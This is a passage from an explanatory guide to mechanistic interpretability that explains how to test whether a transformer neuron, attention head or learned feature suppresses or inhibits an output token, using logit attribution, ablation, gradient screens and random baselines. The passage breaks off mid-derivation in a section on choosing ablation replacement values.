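# How to tell whether part of a neural network inhibits an output

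## What it means to say that part of a network inhibits an output

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by working out what each part does. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but nobody designs what each part does, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Much of what they report concerns parts that push towards an answer. They also repeatedly find parts that seem to push an answer down, which they have called suppressors, inhibitors, negative heads, gates and erasers, among other things.

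The evidence behind such names varies widely. In some cases a researcher has removed the part and found that the suppressed answer returned, while in others the only evidence is a minus sign in a calculation. What that sign can mean depends on how the network turns its internal activity into an output, so we start there.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the evidence concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

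At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small. The list starts out as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later papers take this picture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). If an early layer has added something that favours the word "love", a later layer can counter it only by adding a vector that points the other way, which is one reason to expect a model to have negative parts.

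Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons add vectors to the stream. An attention head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones. It mixes what those positions hold according to the weights, transforms the mixture, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It computes one number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons.

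Heads and neurons are convenient to study because the architecture already defines them, but they may not be the right parts to study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with learned features instead. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to express the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and they treat each direction as one element of the computation. "Unit" here means any neuron, head, feature or direction.

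After the last layer the model rescales the stream (a step known as normalisation) and takes its dot product with one fixed vector per token, the token's unembedding vector. The result is a raw score for each token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $l$ into probabilities:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{l_A}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

### Why lowering is relative

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. A unit can therefore lower a token's logit without lowering its probability. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, a unit that subtracts 1 from the first token's logit and 3 from each of the others raises the first token's probability.

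| Change | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Take 1 from A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Add 1 to both B and C | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Add 1 to B alone | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Halve all three | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

A unit that subtracts 1 from the logit of output A has exactly the same effect on the output probabilities as a unit that adds 1 to every other logit. Calling the first a suppressor of A and the second a promoter of the other outputs describes which logits each unit changes, but no measurement of the probabilities can distinguish them.

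The usual remedy is to subtract the mean logit, so that a token's score is its distance above or below the average token. The unit that took 1 from A contributed (−1, 0, 0), which has a mean of −1/3 and becomes (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The unit that raised the other two contributed (0, 1, 1), which has a mean of 2/3 and becomes the same vector, so the two descriptions now agree. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) both centre logits in this way before measuring anything. The method also works without access to a model's logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proves that centring the log-probabilities, which commercial interfaces sometimes release, gives the same numbers as centring the hidden logits.

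Centring assumes that the plain average over the vocabulary is a sensible thing to compare with, and that average counts every token equally, including the tens of thousands that had no chance of coming next. Suppose A, B and C hold nearly all the probability in a vocabulary of 50,257. A unit that adds 1 to B alone now makes a centred contribution to A of −1/50,257, which is nothing, and yet A's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.47. Or suppose a unit adds 1 to 25,000 hopeless tokens. Its centred contribution to A is about −0.5, and A's probability hardly moves. For small contributions, the change in A's log-probability is in fact

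$$\Delta \log p_A \approx \Delta_A - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is what the unit adds to the logit of token $j$. The average that matters weights each token by its current probability, and the plain mean is a stand-in for it.

Another option is to choose one rival output, B, and track A's logit minus B's. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so no mean is involved. The drawback is that somebody has to pick the rival, and the difference shrinks in the same way whether the unit lowered A or raised B. "This unit lowers A" is short for "lowers A compared with something", so it helps to check what A was compared with.

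### Reading a unit's effect, and intervening on it

Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of a token splits into one share per unit. *Direct logit attribution* is the calculation of that share. For a unit $u$ that adds the vector $o_u$ to the final position, and a token $t$ with unembedding vector $w_t$,

$$\text{DLA}(u,t) = o_u \cdot w_t$$

If the unit writes (0.5, −1) and the token's unembedding vector $w_t$ is (1, 2), the share is 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1.5. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from $w_t$ first centres the result.

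The split is exact only if the scale of the normalisation step is held fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives direct logit attribution from the claim that the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs, which is true only under that condition. McGrath and colleagues explicitly fix the scale at its value in the actual run. Usually this does little harm, but Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium for which it hides nearly all of the effect. The neuron's direct effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model. When they increased its activation, the normalisation scale rose, all the logits moved closer together and the prediction became less certain. This is roughly the case in the last row of the table, where A loses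 probability although no unit has directly lowered its logit.

A related tool, the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final step to the whole stream at an intermediate layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the output pseudo-logits, the prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as the same idea applied to individual components. The lens can show whether a token already scored highly before the supposed suppressor acted.

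Both tools read activity through the output step, but some units act mainly through later parts of the network. A neuron may matter because a later head uses its output, or because it changes which positions a later head attends to. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that projecting such a unit directly onto the vocabulary captures a side effect and produces an illusory interpretation. In its example, the correct reading multiplies the neuron's output by the later head's matrix and then by the unembedding. The paper criticizes many studies for skipping this step and justifying the result by its plausibility. That criticism seems fair, and it applies fairly strongly to minus signs, because people can nearly always think of an explanation for a list of words that a unit appears to oppose.

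Interfering with the model solves this problem. *Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with something uninformative, such as zero, an average or a value from unrelated text, and lets the rest of the network run. The choice of replacement can change the answer. *Activation patching* copies a unit's activation from one run into another. For example, one could run the model on "The capital of France is", store a head's output, and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". Patching can therefore add a unit's activity where it was missing as well as remove it.

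Interventions measure the total effect, which includes everything that later parts do in response, whereas direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. The two can differ greatly. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later parts change their output and make up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures layer by layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that ask for facts, and found little correlation between them except in the late layers. A negative direct effect is therefore weak evidence of what removing the unit will do.

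### Four claims of rising strength

A unit makes a *negative contribution* to a target when what it writes lowers the target's score on some inputs. After centring, a unit's contributions across the vocabulary sum to zero, so any unit that affects the logits unevenly must make a negative contribution to some token. This is only interesting when the tokens it lowers have something in common. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons, which they call suppression neurons, by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and searching for a long tail of strongly negative values. One neuron they found lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Because the evidence for the name comes from the weights, this report describes them as neurons with a coherent negative contribution and treats them as good candidates for stronger claims of inhibition.

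A unit *suppresses* a target if an intervention shows that removing the unit raises the target, or that adding the unit's activity lowers it, while the rest of the network is free to respond. Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of −0.5 on a token's score. If removing the head raises the score by 0.2, the head suppresses the token, but by less than its direct effect. If later parts of the network compensate fully, removing the head leaves the score unchanged, so the head does not suppress the token even though its direct effect is negative.

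*Inhibition* requires three further things: the target had real support, the unit acts under a condition that someone can state, and someone has traced the route by which it acts. Work on image models shows most clearly why support matters. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, ask how a network could build a banana feature that stays inactive for a duck's bill. In the networks they study, the ReLU function replaces every negative total with zero, so pushing an inactive feature further down has no effect. Negative weights matter for images that both excite and oppose the feature, where it would wrongly switch on without them. Softmax has no such floor, but support still matters. A unit that lowers a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten million has suppressed it, but it would be odd to say that the unit held it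 back.

There is slight evidence that suppression neurons do inhibit their target tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress, and guess that they respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain. This correlation shows that the target was a plausible output when the neurons fired, but not what would have happened without them.

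A *veto* is inhibition that keeps the target out even when its support is strong. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, a unit that subtracts 3 from A's logit lowers A's probability from 0.67 to 0.09. If the rest of the network supports A at 6 instead of 2, the same unit still subtracts 3, leaving A with a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.84. The unit therefore inhibits A but does not veto it. To veto A, a unit would have to subtract more as the support grows, or block the route by which the support arrives. Testing for a veto requires greatly increasing the target's support and checking whether its probability stays low, which removing the unit alone doesn't do.

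Published papers don't follow this scale. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, define negative heads as heads that mainly reduce a model's confidence in particular completions. McGrath and colleagues describe late MLP layers that erase what earlier layers wrote and also turn down the most likely token. Hamblin and colleagues are interested only in inhibition that opposes actual excitation, while Gurnee and colleagues use "suppression" for a pattern in the weights. Each usage is clear enough within its own paper, but taking a word from one paper can mislead a reader into assuming the evidence of another. From here on, the four terms therefore keep the meanings above, whatever name a unit's discoverers gave it.

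### A word from neuroscience

Excitation and inhibition are biological terms, and they fit brains better than artificial networks. An inhibitory signal moves the receiving cell away from its firing threshold. With known exceptions, a neuron in the brain releases the same set of chemical transmitters at all its connections, so most neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory. It therefore makes sense to call a neuron inhibitory without saying what it inhibits.

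An artificial neuron can raise some outputs and lower others. Gurnee and colleagues describe partition neurons, which split the vocabulary in two. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that don't, so whether it is inhibitory depends on the target token. An attention head's effect varies even more, because what it writes depends on what it attends to. The same head can lower "love" in one sentence and "Beijing" in another. In a transformer, inhibition is therefore a relation between a unit and a target under some condition.

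### What a wrong label costs

Sharkey and colleagues treat the description of a component as a hypothesis that needs validation. They say people hope to use such descriptions to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and to change the systems' internal mechanisms.

Labelling a part of a network as inhibitory can mislead engineers about whether the model needs it. Earlier studies of narrow tasks found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the correct answer, and on that evidence an engineer might reasonably remove it. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text and concluded that it mainly suppresses words the model is about to copy from earlier in the passage. Removing it would increase the model's prediction error overall, because lowering a wrong word's probability leaves more for the right one. McDougall and colleagues also warn that a method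 that searches only for parts that help with a task can miss the negative ones and give an incomplete explanation.

Relying on the wrong part to prevent an output could do more harm than removing it. Suppose a developer believes that a unit blocks instructions for making a weapon whatever the prompt, when it only subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of the words that would begin them. Blocking and subtracting give the same results on the test prompts. But a prompt that supports those words strongly enough will outweigh the subtraction, by the same arithmetic that raised A from 0.09 to 0.84.

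## Finding candidate units

Language models of modest size have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer can add another hundred thousand features. That is too many to test carefully against every possible target, so researchers screen them first by computing a quick score for every unit, then look closely at the units with the highest and lowest scores. The score can come from the weights alone, from the unit's direct contributions on real text, or from removing the unit and running the model again.

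### Reading the weights

The screen that takes the least compute requires no text. Gurnee and colleagues found their suppression neurons by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number per token, which is the amount that one unit of activation adds to that token's logit (ignoring the final normalisation). They then sorted neurons by the variance, skew and kurtosis of these numbers. Variance measures how widely the numbers spread. Skew is the average cube of each number's signed distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and it is negative when the long tail is on the low side. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same distance. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is much higher when a few tokens are far from the rest.

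Some invented profiles over a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens show how the classes come apart:

| Class | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on 500 tokens, −1 on 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | Bell-shaped noise | Any | 0 | 3 |

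Prediction and suppression neurons also tend to occur at different depths. In five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons become steadily more common after about the halfway point, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end of the network. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which might have produced this pattern by itself, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. They also found that many prediction and suppression neurons can act on the same group of tokens, such as years, which complicates experiments that remove neurons one at a time.

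All this takes one matrix multiplication per layer, but the profile covers only the direct route to the output, so it is most useful in late layers. For example, Neuronpedia, a website of dashboards for learned features, has a feature from layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the automatic label "cleaning". Its most negative tokens include "interviewer", "volunteering" and "-cost", its most positive include "election", and all the listed values are tiny, between 0.06 and 0.08 in absolute value. The feature may well affect what the model writes about cleaning, but if so it does that through later layers, and the token list doesn't show how. The method also doesn't work for attention heads, because they have no fixed output vector.

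Running the model on a little text makes its weights more informative. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) ran Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens to find neurons that detect particular words. A neuron qualified if a set of up to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them was present. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

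Earlier researchers had looked only at the tokens each neuron raises most. Voita and colleagues also looked at the tokens it lowers most, and often found the token the neuron detects among them. For example, one neuron in layer 10 fires on "school" and its variants, raises "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers "school". Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons lower the tokens that trigger them, well above the roughly 50% expected if their output vectors were unrelated to their triggers.

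These neurons have a different target, though. "School" rarely follows "school" anyway. Voita and colleagues think the neurons remove information about the current word while the model turns its representation of that word into a prediction of the next one. If this is right, the next-token logit of "school" is a poor measure of what the neurons do, and a proper test would measure how much information about the current word later layers can still recover.

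### The sign problem in gated neurons

Both papers are about three years old and cover even older models. OPT uses ReLU, whose output is never negative, and GPT-2 uses GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. Strong activations in both models are therefore positive, so the output weights determine whether a neuron raises or lowers a token's logit. The output weights alone don't determine this in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models.

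These models have gated neurons. Each one takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ (after normalisation) and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called Swish:

$$a(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It then adds $a(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. (Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish, which makes little difference here.) Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, and slightly below zero in between. Suppose one unit of activation takes 0.1 from a token's logit:

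| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | −0.57 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | +0.57 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| −10 | 2 or −2 | About 0 | About 0 |

The same neuron, with the same weights, lowers the token on some inputs and raises it on others.

A worse problem with sorting neurons by skew is that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the skew of a gated neuron's vocabulary profile without changing the neuron's behaviour (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The GPT-2 method would therefore label one gated neuron a suppression neuron and an equivalent neuron with flipped signs a prediction neuron. High kurtosis still means that a neuron singles out a few tokens, but the sign of the skew means very little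 until someone runs text through the model and records whether the neuron's activations are positive or negative.

Gerstner and Schütze avoid this by comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes. Their main measure is the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and unchanged by the double flip. They combine it with the size of the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, dropping the sign because the flip would change it. With a cutoff of 0.5, neurons fall into six classes:

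| Input against output | Gate also aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A depletion neuron reads a direction and writes in the opposite direction. A conditional depletion neuron does this when its gate detects something else. For example, the gate might detect that a verb is due next, while the directions the neuron reads and writes both concern the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron then subtracts "review" if it was present and adds it if its opposite was present.

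They applied this to 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are few and mostly in the last layers. In GPT-2, the neurons that would count as depletion neurons are mostly in early layers, so the location of opposing neurons in an older model is a poor guide to where they are in a newer one.

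A depletion neuron is a reasonable candidate for a suppressor, but the label can mislead, as one of their case studies shows. Neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B has output weights that point away from "again". It often fires positively on punctuation when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", which lowers "again", perhaps to keep a similar word out. After the token "once", the gate reading is slightly negative and the input reading is positive (the third row of the table of signs above), so the neuron reinforces "again". Calling it the neuron that suppresses "again" would therefore be wrong in an important case, because "again" is a likely continuation of "once".

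Another of their examples, a conditional depletion neuron, promotes "these" when the model expects "today" or "nowadays", apparently because "these days" would fit. Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, and offer their readings as possible ones. They had planned the ablation experiments but not yet done them. So the classes describe geometry, specifically which neurons write against something they read, and don't establish what happens to the output.

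### Counting the two poles separately

A neuron may do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so it makes sense to describe each direction separately. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026). In passages reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand some 2–4%.

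Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that networks represent unrelated things with one unit. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, rounded shapes lower its activation.

The 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023, while at OpenAI, though people quickly compared them. The two figures come from different models and count different things. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, gives a fairer comparison. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is still a big increase, though some of it must come from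 asking a less demanding question.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with unrelated meanings. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing that you understand all of it, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

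The second worry seems more serious for anyone looking for suppressors. Cammarata allows for small secondary effects alongside a pole's main role and for some use of weak activations. The "again" neuron reinforces its word through weak negative activations, which a one-line summary of its main role would very likely leave out. A pole's role, in this sense, also mostly describes what makes it fire, so a pole that always fires for V-shapes could raise one output and lower another. Counting poles is still useful in a screen, because a gated neuron should have two entries in the ranking, one for each sign of its activation. The technical companion paper, which should show how each pole was judged in the audit, had not appeared when the essay came out.

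### Ranking by direct contribution on real text

The second screen is to run the model on a dataset, compute each unit's direct logit attribution for the target, and sort the units from most negative to most positive. This avoids the gating problem because it uses the units' actual activations, including their signs. It also works for attention heads. It takes one forward pass per text plus a dot product per unit, which is little enough compute to cover every neuron in a fairly large model.

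The ranking depends heavily on how contributions are averaged. A unit might subtract 2 from the target's logit on one prompt in a hundred and add 0.02 on each of the others. Its mean contribution is −0.0002, so it would rank in the middle, among units that do nothing. Yet a unit that acts strongly under a rare condition is what most people mean by an inhibitor. Summing the negative contributions separately would reveal this unit, as would ranking units by their most negative 1% of cases.

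The choice of target matters as much. If the target is the correct answer on a narrow task, the top-ranked units will be those that oppose correct answers on that task, whatever they do elsewhere. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied looked harmful on a narrow task, but not when they tested it on ordinary text. Using the model's top prediction as the target gives a more general list, but that list may include many units that make every prediction slightly less confident.

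Like the weights, this screen doesn't measure a unit's effects through later layers, so a low rank is not a reason to drop an early unit.

### Ranking by what removal does

The third screen measures the total effect by ablating each unit in turn, running the rest of the model, and ranking units by how much the target rises. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts, that means 14,400 runs, which takes little compute. Screening neurons takes many more runs because there are so many neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time, which took 884,736 replies. A hundred questions would have taken about 88 million.

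So researchers usually estimate the effect of ablation from gradients. If $m$ is the target's score, $a$ a unit's activation and $a_0$ the value that would replace it, then

$$\Delta m \approx (a_0 - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. A positive score predicts that removing the unit would raise the target. The online essay *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that this kind of score works well for choosing candidates but overestimates the effects of large interventions, because of normalisation and what later parts of the network do. It also finds that some individual neurons suppress generic tokens, though only on one base model and a few prompt families.

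A screen can overestimate a unit's effect without much harm, because the real ablation comes afterwards. Missing an inhibitor is worse, and the plain gradient can miss the strongest ones. For example, suppose a feature outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If an inhibitor contributes −5 and the feature's other inputs contribute 3, the total is −2 and the feature is off. A small change in the inhibitor leaves it off, so the gradient and the predicted effect are both zero. But removing the inhibitor would raise the feature to 3.

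Integrated Gradients, an older method, handles this case by averaging the gradient over steps between the unit's baseline value and its actual one. In the early steps the feature is still on and the inhibitor's effect shows, so the average is the correct −3. Each extra step requires another backward pass. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ten steps on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with those of RelP, a newer method that needs only one backward pass. RelP computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model in which every nonlinear operation has a fixed multiplier.

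The test was subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour nearly perfectly. This is a strong result for finding the neurons behind a behaviour, but RelP can underestimate suppressors because it holds attention patterns and the normalisation scale fixed. If a unit lowers an output by redirecting a later head's attention, RelP doesn't count that effect. It also doesn't count the effect an entropy neuron has through the normalisation scale.

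Even exact ablation misses some units when it removes them one at a time. If the feature in the example had two inhibitors of −5 each, removing either one would leave the total at −2 and the feature off, so neither would appear to matter. This is probably common, since Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons acting on the same group of tokens. It is therefore worth removing whole groups of similar neurons.

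### Why common tools pass over suppressors

The usual way to find out what a unit does is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for a theme. This shows which inputs activate the unit, but not which outputs it suppresses. Someone who looked only at the top examples for the OPT neuron that fires on "school" would correctly call it a school neuron, but would miss that it suppresses "school" as an output.

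The texts can be misleading when they don't contain the word that the unit makes less likely. For example, many of the "again" neuron's strongest positive activations come just before "meanwhile" or "instead", so a reader would naturally guess that the neuron predicts "meanwhile". Sorting by the largest positive activation also hides all negative and weak activations. The simplest fix is to collect examples from both ends and the middle of the activation range, and to list next to each one the tokens that the model would have ranked higher without the unit.

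Searches for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, can miss inhibitory units for a different reason. They commonly score units by their effect on the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Arora and colleagues, for example, build a circuit from the $k$ units with the highest attribution. If such a ranking keeps the sign of the score, units that lower the right answer's logit come last and are left out, whereas ranking by absolute value keeps them.

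The standard check on a finished circuit can reveal the loss. Faithfulness compares the circuit $C$ with the whole model $M$, where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every unit ablated:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose promoting units add 5 to the logit difference, a suppressor subtracts 2, and the score with everything ablated is 0. The whole model then scores 3. A circuit that contains only the promoters scores 5, so its faithfulness is 5/3, while the ideal value is 1. A faithfulness well above 1 therefore suggests that the circuit omits something negative. A researcher who assumes that a higher number means a better circuit will mistake this for success. Attribution graphs, which show the influences between learned features, include negative influences as negative edges.

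### What a screen finds when nothing is there

A screen for inhibitory units will return candidates even if the data is pure noise. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the lowest of that many random draws from a bell curve lies about four standard deviations below the mean. A neuron with no relation to any token will therefore still have one that it seems to oppose strongly. GPT-2 Small has about 1.85 billion pairs of neuron and token, so a search across all of them will find even more extreme values by chance. For example, one Neuronpedia dashboard for a feature in an early layer of GPT-2 Small lists "liness" and "clean", which seem related, among the most positive tokens. The most negative tokens start with "yip", "doms" and "CVE", which have no obvious connection. The dashboard would list ten negative tokens for any feature, and their values, which go down to −0.85, are hard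 to interpret without knowing how negative they would be for a meaningless direction.

The results of a weight screen can be compared directly with those from random vectors. This takes one random vector per neuron, matched in length and passed through the same unembedding matrix. The real matrix is important because token vectors are not evenly spread, so a random direction may also produce a long tail. Negative tails are worth following up if they stand out from the random set. It also helps to mix the lists of bottom tokens from real neurons and random vectors, then have someone judge which lists have a theme without knowing which is which.

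Gurnee and colleagues used several such baselines for other questions. To measure whether neurons in separately trained models fire on the same text, they compared real neurons with random mixtures of a layer's neurons, and only 1–5% of neurons passed their threshold. In their search for neurons that switch off attention heads, the baseline was random vectors. When they intervened on a neuron, they did the same to 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. This last comparison suits a screen by ablation, where the random units should come from the same layer and have activations of similar size. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports random, sign and position controls. A sign control pushes the unit the opposite way, which should reverse the effect on the target, and a position control intervenes at a different token.

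A broader comparison is to run the same screen on a randomly initialised, untrained network with the same architecture. Any candidates found there must come from the architecture, the vocabulary, the text or the screening method rather than from learning. This comparison matters most for learned features. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on the activations of an untrained transformer just as well as on those of a trained one, and the usual summary scores often fail to separate features that reflect learned computation from artefacts. This may be because text already has a structure of many overlapping features, which random layers largely preserve. A negative tail on such a feature would reflect the text rather than any inhibition the model had learned.

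The last comparison is between the units' effects on the prompts used to select them and their effects on new prompts. The 20 most negative units out of 400,000 rank there partly because of luck on the selection prompts, so their average effect on those prompts overstates their usual effect. Arora and colleagues chose their circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and measured them on 40 others. A list of candidate suppressors needs the same kind of split, with enough prompts in the second set to include the rare condition under which a unit might act.

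## Testing whether removing the unit raises the target

A screen can pick out a unit that seems to lower a target. To confirm that it does, you have to change the unit's activity and check whether the target changes. The basic experiment takes a few lines of code, but it is hard to choose what to replace the unit's activity with and what to measure. A bad choice of either can make an ordinary unit look like a suppressor.

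### The procedure

1. Fix the target, a rival to compare it with, and two sets of prompts, one where the unit is active and one where it is idle.
2. Choose the value that will replace the unit's activation.
3. Run the model on each prompt from the first set, once normally and once with the replacement. If the unit suppresses the target, the target should score higher in the second run.
4. Reverse the test. On the prompts where the unit was idle, insert activity stored from the first set. The target should now fall.
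5. Repeat both tests at intermediate strengths, then on control units.

The code that removes the unit is worth checking first, because it may remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for removing single attention heads from GPT-2 Small. In each layer, the model multiplies the combined output of all twelve heads by one matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The program should have zeroed one head's slice of the matrix's input, but it zeroed a slice of the matrix's output, where the heads were already mixed together. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang now runs a short test first to confirm that the intervention zeroes one head's slice, leaves the others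 unchanged, and stops affecting the output once it is switched off.

### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a unit. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and a higher activation might make later layers favor the answer "True". On a false statement, zeroing the neuron lowers its activation from 2 to 0, which makes "False" more likely. The neuron then looks like it suppresses "False", although its low value of 2 was already helping "False".

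Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure this overshoot. They pair each prompt $x$ with a partner $x'$ that has the opposite answer, and take the midpoint $m$ of the unit's two activations, $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. Any replacement value $v$ then has a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a(x')-a(x)}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For the neuron above:

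| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Zeroing doubles the neuron's signal on the false statement instead of removing it. The overshoot grows as the two activations get closer. If they were 4.5 and 3.5, zeroing would be a dose of −8 on the true statement and 8 on the false one.

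Zeroing can also mislead through the normalisation step, which divides the stream by its overall size $S$. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream to some smaller size $S'$, and this magnifies everything that remains. For a head with no later parts to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

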